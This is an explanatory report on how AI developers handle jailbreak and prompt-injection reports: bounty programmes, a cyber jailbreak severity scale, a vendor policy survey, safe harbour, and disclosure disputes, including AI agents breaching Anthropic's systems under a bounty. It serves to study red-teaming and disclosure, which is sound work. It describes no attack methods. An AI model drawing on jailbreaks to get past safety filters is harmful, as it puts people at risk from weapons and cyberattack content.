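OpenAI runs separate bounties for jailbreaks in its highest-risk areas. In July 2025, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) set a fixed test of ten questions on biological and chemical safety. The first person to get ChatGPT's agent to answer all ten with a single prompt would win $25,000, and the first team to do it with several prompts would win $10,000. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, cut the test to five questions and kept the top prize at $25,000.

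A fixed test avoids much of the difficulty of triaging jailbreaks, because a prompt either gets all the answers or it doesn't. But it excludes any flaw the test doesn't cover. The 2025 round covered chemistry and biology, while the 2026 test covered only biology, so a jailbreak that works only for nerve agents seems to no longer qualify.

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled the biology bounty's reward to $50,000 and made the programme private. The private format changed little, since earlier rounds also had vetted entrants and NDAs. The more useful change is that the programme no longer has an end date and will cover new models as they come out, starting with GPT-5.6.

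Anthropic has a similar bounty for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that got past filters it had not yet released (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). In May 2025, participants moved to a successor programme. Anthropic said it kept the bounty invite-only so that it could give timely feedback.

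In 2026, Anthropic opened another reporting channel on very different terms. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, the US government had shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model days after launch because of an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks. When the model returned, Anthropic invited security researchers to report such jailbreaks through HackerOne.

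| Programme | What counts | Who may take part | Top payment | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Prompt injection and other abuse risks, but not jailbreaks | Anyone can apply | $7,500 | Follows the rules of OpenAI's security bounty |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biology | Vetted applicants | $50,000 | NDA |
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Universal jailbreaks on weapons of mass destruction | Invited researchers | $25,000 (2025 round) | Only with Anthropic's consent |
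| Anthropic's Fable 5 programme | Jailbreaks for cyberattacks | Anyone | Nothing | Yes, after coordinating the timing with Anthropic |

In these programmes, a researcher who finds a jailbreak can have the money or the right to publish, but not both.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic made its Fable 5 programme more open because of government pressure, not because hacking is the greater danger. A more charitable explanation is that nobody can take back a published jailbreak for biological weapons. That would justify a delay, but Anthropic's ban on publishing covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Those might still work on another company's model, which is a reason to withhold the exact prompt but hardly to forbid all mention of the jailbreak.

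Anthropic also published a draft scale that rates cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are working on it too. The rating depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of target or attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of it

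A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores 0, however easy it is to use. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find it in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Anthropic can raise a jailbreak's rating above the calculated level but can't lower it. Publishing the scale makes it harder for Anthropic to dismiss a report, though the company still grades reports about its own model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that participants in the weapons bounties can't see the grading criteria.

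### Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete way to report a jailbreak. They name Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that explicitly exclude jailbreaks. The companies give their reasons in the policies that Piao and colleagues collected for their survey of AI vendors, which runs to August 2025.

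Google's policy said that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that fully preventing jailbreaks might be "completely infeasible". The first point makes sense for privacy, since people who jailbreak their own chat don't see anyone else's data, but not for the nerve agent recipe, which could be used to harm people outside the chat. On feasibility, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

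Google prefers people to report bad responses through its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found that the thumbs-down button gave no acknowledgement. Users could flag a particular response but had nowhere to explain the method behind it, which an engineer would need to know.

Meta's reason was that some AI flaws "cannot consistently be reproduced". OpenAI's 50% rule is one way to handle that problem, at least for flaws that can be reproduced often enough.

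These companies still accept reports of some model flaws. Piao and colleagues put Google, Microsoft and Meta among the nine vendors that did most to encourage reports about AI. Google had a separate programme for abuse risks, and Microsoft published a table for rating the severity of AI flaws. Microsoft also changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the survey, mainly to adjust how it evaluates and pays for reports.

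Amazon added AI to its existing policy, with less guidance. It treated some complaints about a model's output as questions of responsible AI use, with "no clear application security impact". That is reasonable for a security team, but Commitment 4 was also meant to cover unsafe behaviour.

### What 264 vendors accept

Piao and colleagues compiled a list of 264 companies from product lists in nine AI categories published by Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for each company's policy on its own website, on bug bounty platforms and in security.txt files, a standard way for websites to publish security contacts. They found 168 policies or contact pages and coded each by hand for its statements about AI.

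| Approach to AI flaws | Vendors |
|---|---|
| Encourages AI reports and gives detailed guidance | 9 |
| Lists AI products or flaws in its ordinary policy | 29 |
| Sends AI issues to a separate, unpaid channel | 8 |
| Has a policy or contact that doesn't address AI | 115 |
| Refuses AI reports | 7 |
| Has no reporting channel | 96 |

46 vendors (17%) gave people some way to report at least some AI flaws, 115 (44%) didn't mention them, and 103 (39%) either refused AI reports or had no reporting channel. Vendors that don't mention AI flaws may still fix them. Cursor, a coding tool, had fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, but a researcher couldn't have known that from its policy, which didn't mention AI vulnerabilities.

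The vendors that addressed AI accepted some flaws much more often than others. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted it, as did 10 of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection. Only three of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks accepted them, and only one of the seven that mentioned hallucinations (false statements by a model) did. Vendors usually excluded a flaw because it had no demonstrable security impact, the model was behaving as expected, or staff couldn't reproduce it.

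The narrow scopes poorly match the harms people have reported. Content safety problems such as discrimination, toxic output and misinformation made up 41% of the public AI incidents in the survey, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of them. Incident databases overrepresent events that make the news, so the real gap may be smaller.

Bounties usually paid at least as much for AI flaws as for ordinary bugs. Of the 33 bounties with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same rates for both, nine generally paid more for AI flaws, and four paid less.

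A 2026 poster by Piao and colleagues presents the same survey without new data, so these numbers predate OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. In the survey, OpenAI is still one of the eight vendors with an unpaid side channel.

The survey also helps to update the eight scores of zero on commitment 4. Apple and Nvidia are among the 29 vendors whose policies listed AI products or flaws, though this doesn't show that either pays for jailbreaks. Cohere is among the eight vendors in the survey with a separate, unpaid reporting channel.

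The other five companies are harder to classify because Piao and colleagues don't name them when describing these groups. Palantir and Salesforce have described their bounties in terms broad enough to include AI, and Stability AI has pointed to a page for reporting misuse. The survey's examples don't show whether IBM or Scale AI now has a channel that covers AI.

### Why a bounty may not be enough

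In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel point out that terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which could be read broadly enough to cover ordinary safety testing. They want companies to offer a safe harbour that protects researchers unless there is evidence that they broke the rules for testing.

Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of policies that mention AI, compared with 18% of the others. But a safe harbour for security testing may not protect someone who tests for jailbreaks, particularly if the same policy puts jailbreaks out of scope. Anthropic's old disclosure programme on HackerOne, which has since closed and moved into its bug bounty, shows the distinction. HackerOne's data for the page listed its standard safe harbour as active but left the field for its AI safe harbour blank, which doesn't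 rule out protection but gives researchers little assurance of it.

Even a clear safe harbour can leave room for argument over whether someone followed the rules. In October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral said its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's systems through flaws in business software that Anthropic used, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty. The agents got in within 12 hours and reached salary details and internal chats, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that drew on the Washington Post.

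Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but accused Cathedral of not fully following the bounty's rules and not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral said it had followed best practice and kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the Post's invitation, thought the startup had found a significant problem. But the safe harbour that Longpre and Appel propose wouldn't protect Cathedral if it had broken the rules, however important its finding was.

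Publication is also contested, and Anthropic's terms for it differ by type of flaw. Anthropic says in its general bug bounty policy that it fully supports researchers' right to disclose vulnerabilities publicly, but its weapons bounty forbids public disclosure without permission. Under the traditional norms of responsible disclosure, researchers waited a few months before publishing and could share the flaw privately with other affected companies in the meantime.

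A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the NDAs don't clearly allow a researcher to warn the second company. They would let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They would also add exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers.

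Barton-Cooper has a personal stake in this because he emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. xAI isn't a signatory, but the episode shows that providing an email address for reports doesn't guarantee a substantive response. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may ignore reports for fear that a written record would help someone sue them for negligence. That is plausible, but outsiders couldn't easily tell it apart from understaffing.

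Longpre and Appel proposed a more systematic approach in March 2025, alongside a paper by 34 authors. In a standard flaw report, researchers would identify the system, explain how to reproduce the flaw and name the policy it violates. For a bad output, they would also state how often it appears, which would help in applying tests like OpenAI's 50% rule. A central body would send each report to every affected company and, after a delay, to the public.

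Barton-Cooper and Gleave's version of that body would also grade jailbreaks against a shared standard and pay researchers from a fund that the AI companies contribute to. This would keep companies from grading flaws in their own models and would cover flaws that affect several models. The body would need very good security because it would hold a lot of dangerous material in one place.

Part of this system already exists. CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has handled reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988, works with affected companies to get flaws fixed and helps decide when to publish them. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. The tool is at an early stage, and AI companies don't have to respond to the reports it sends.
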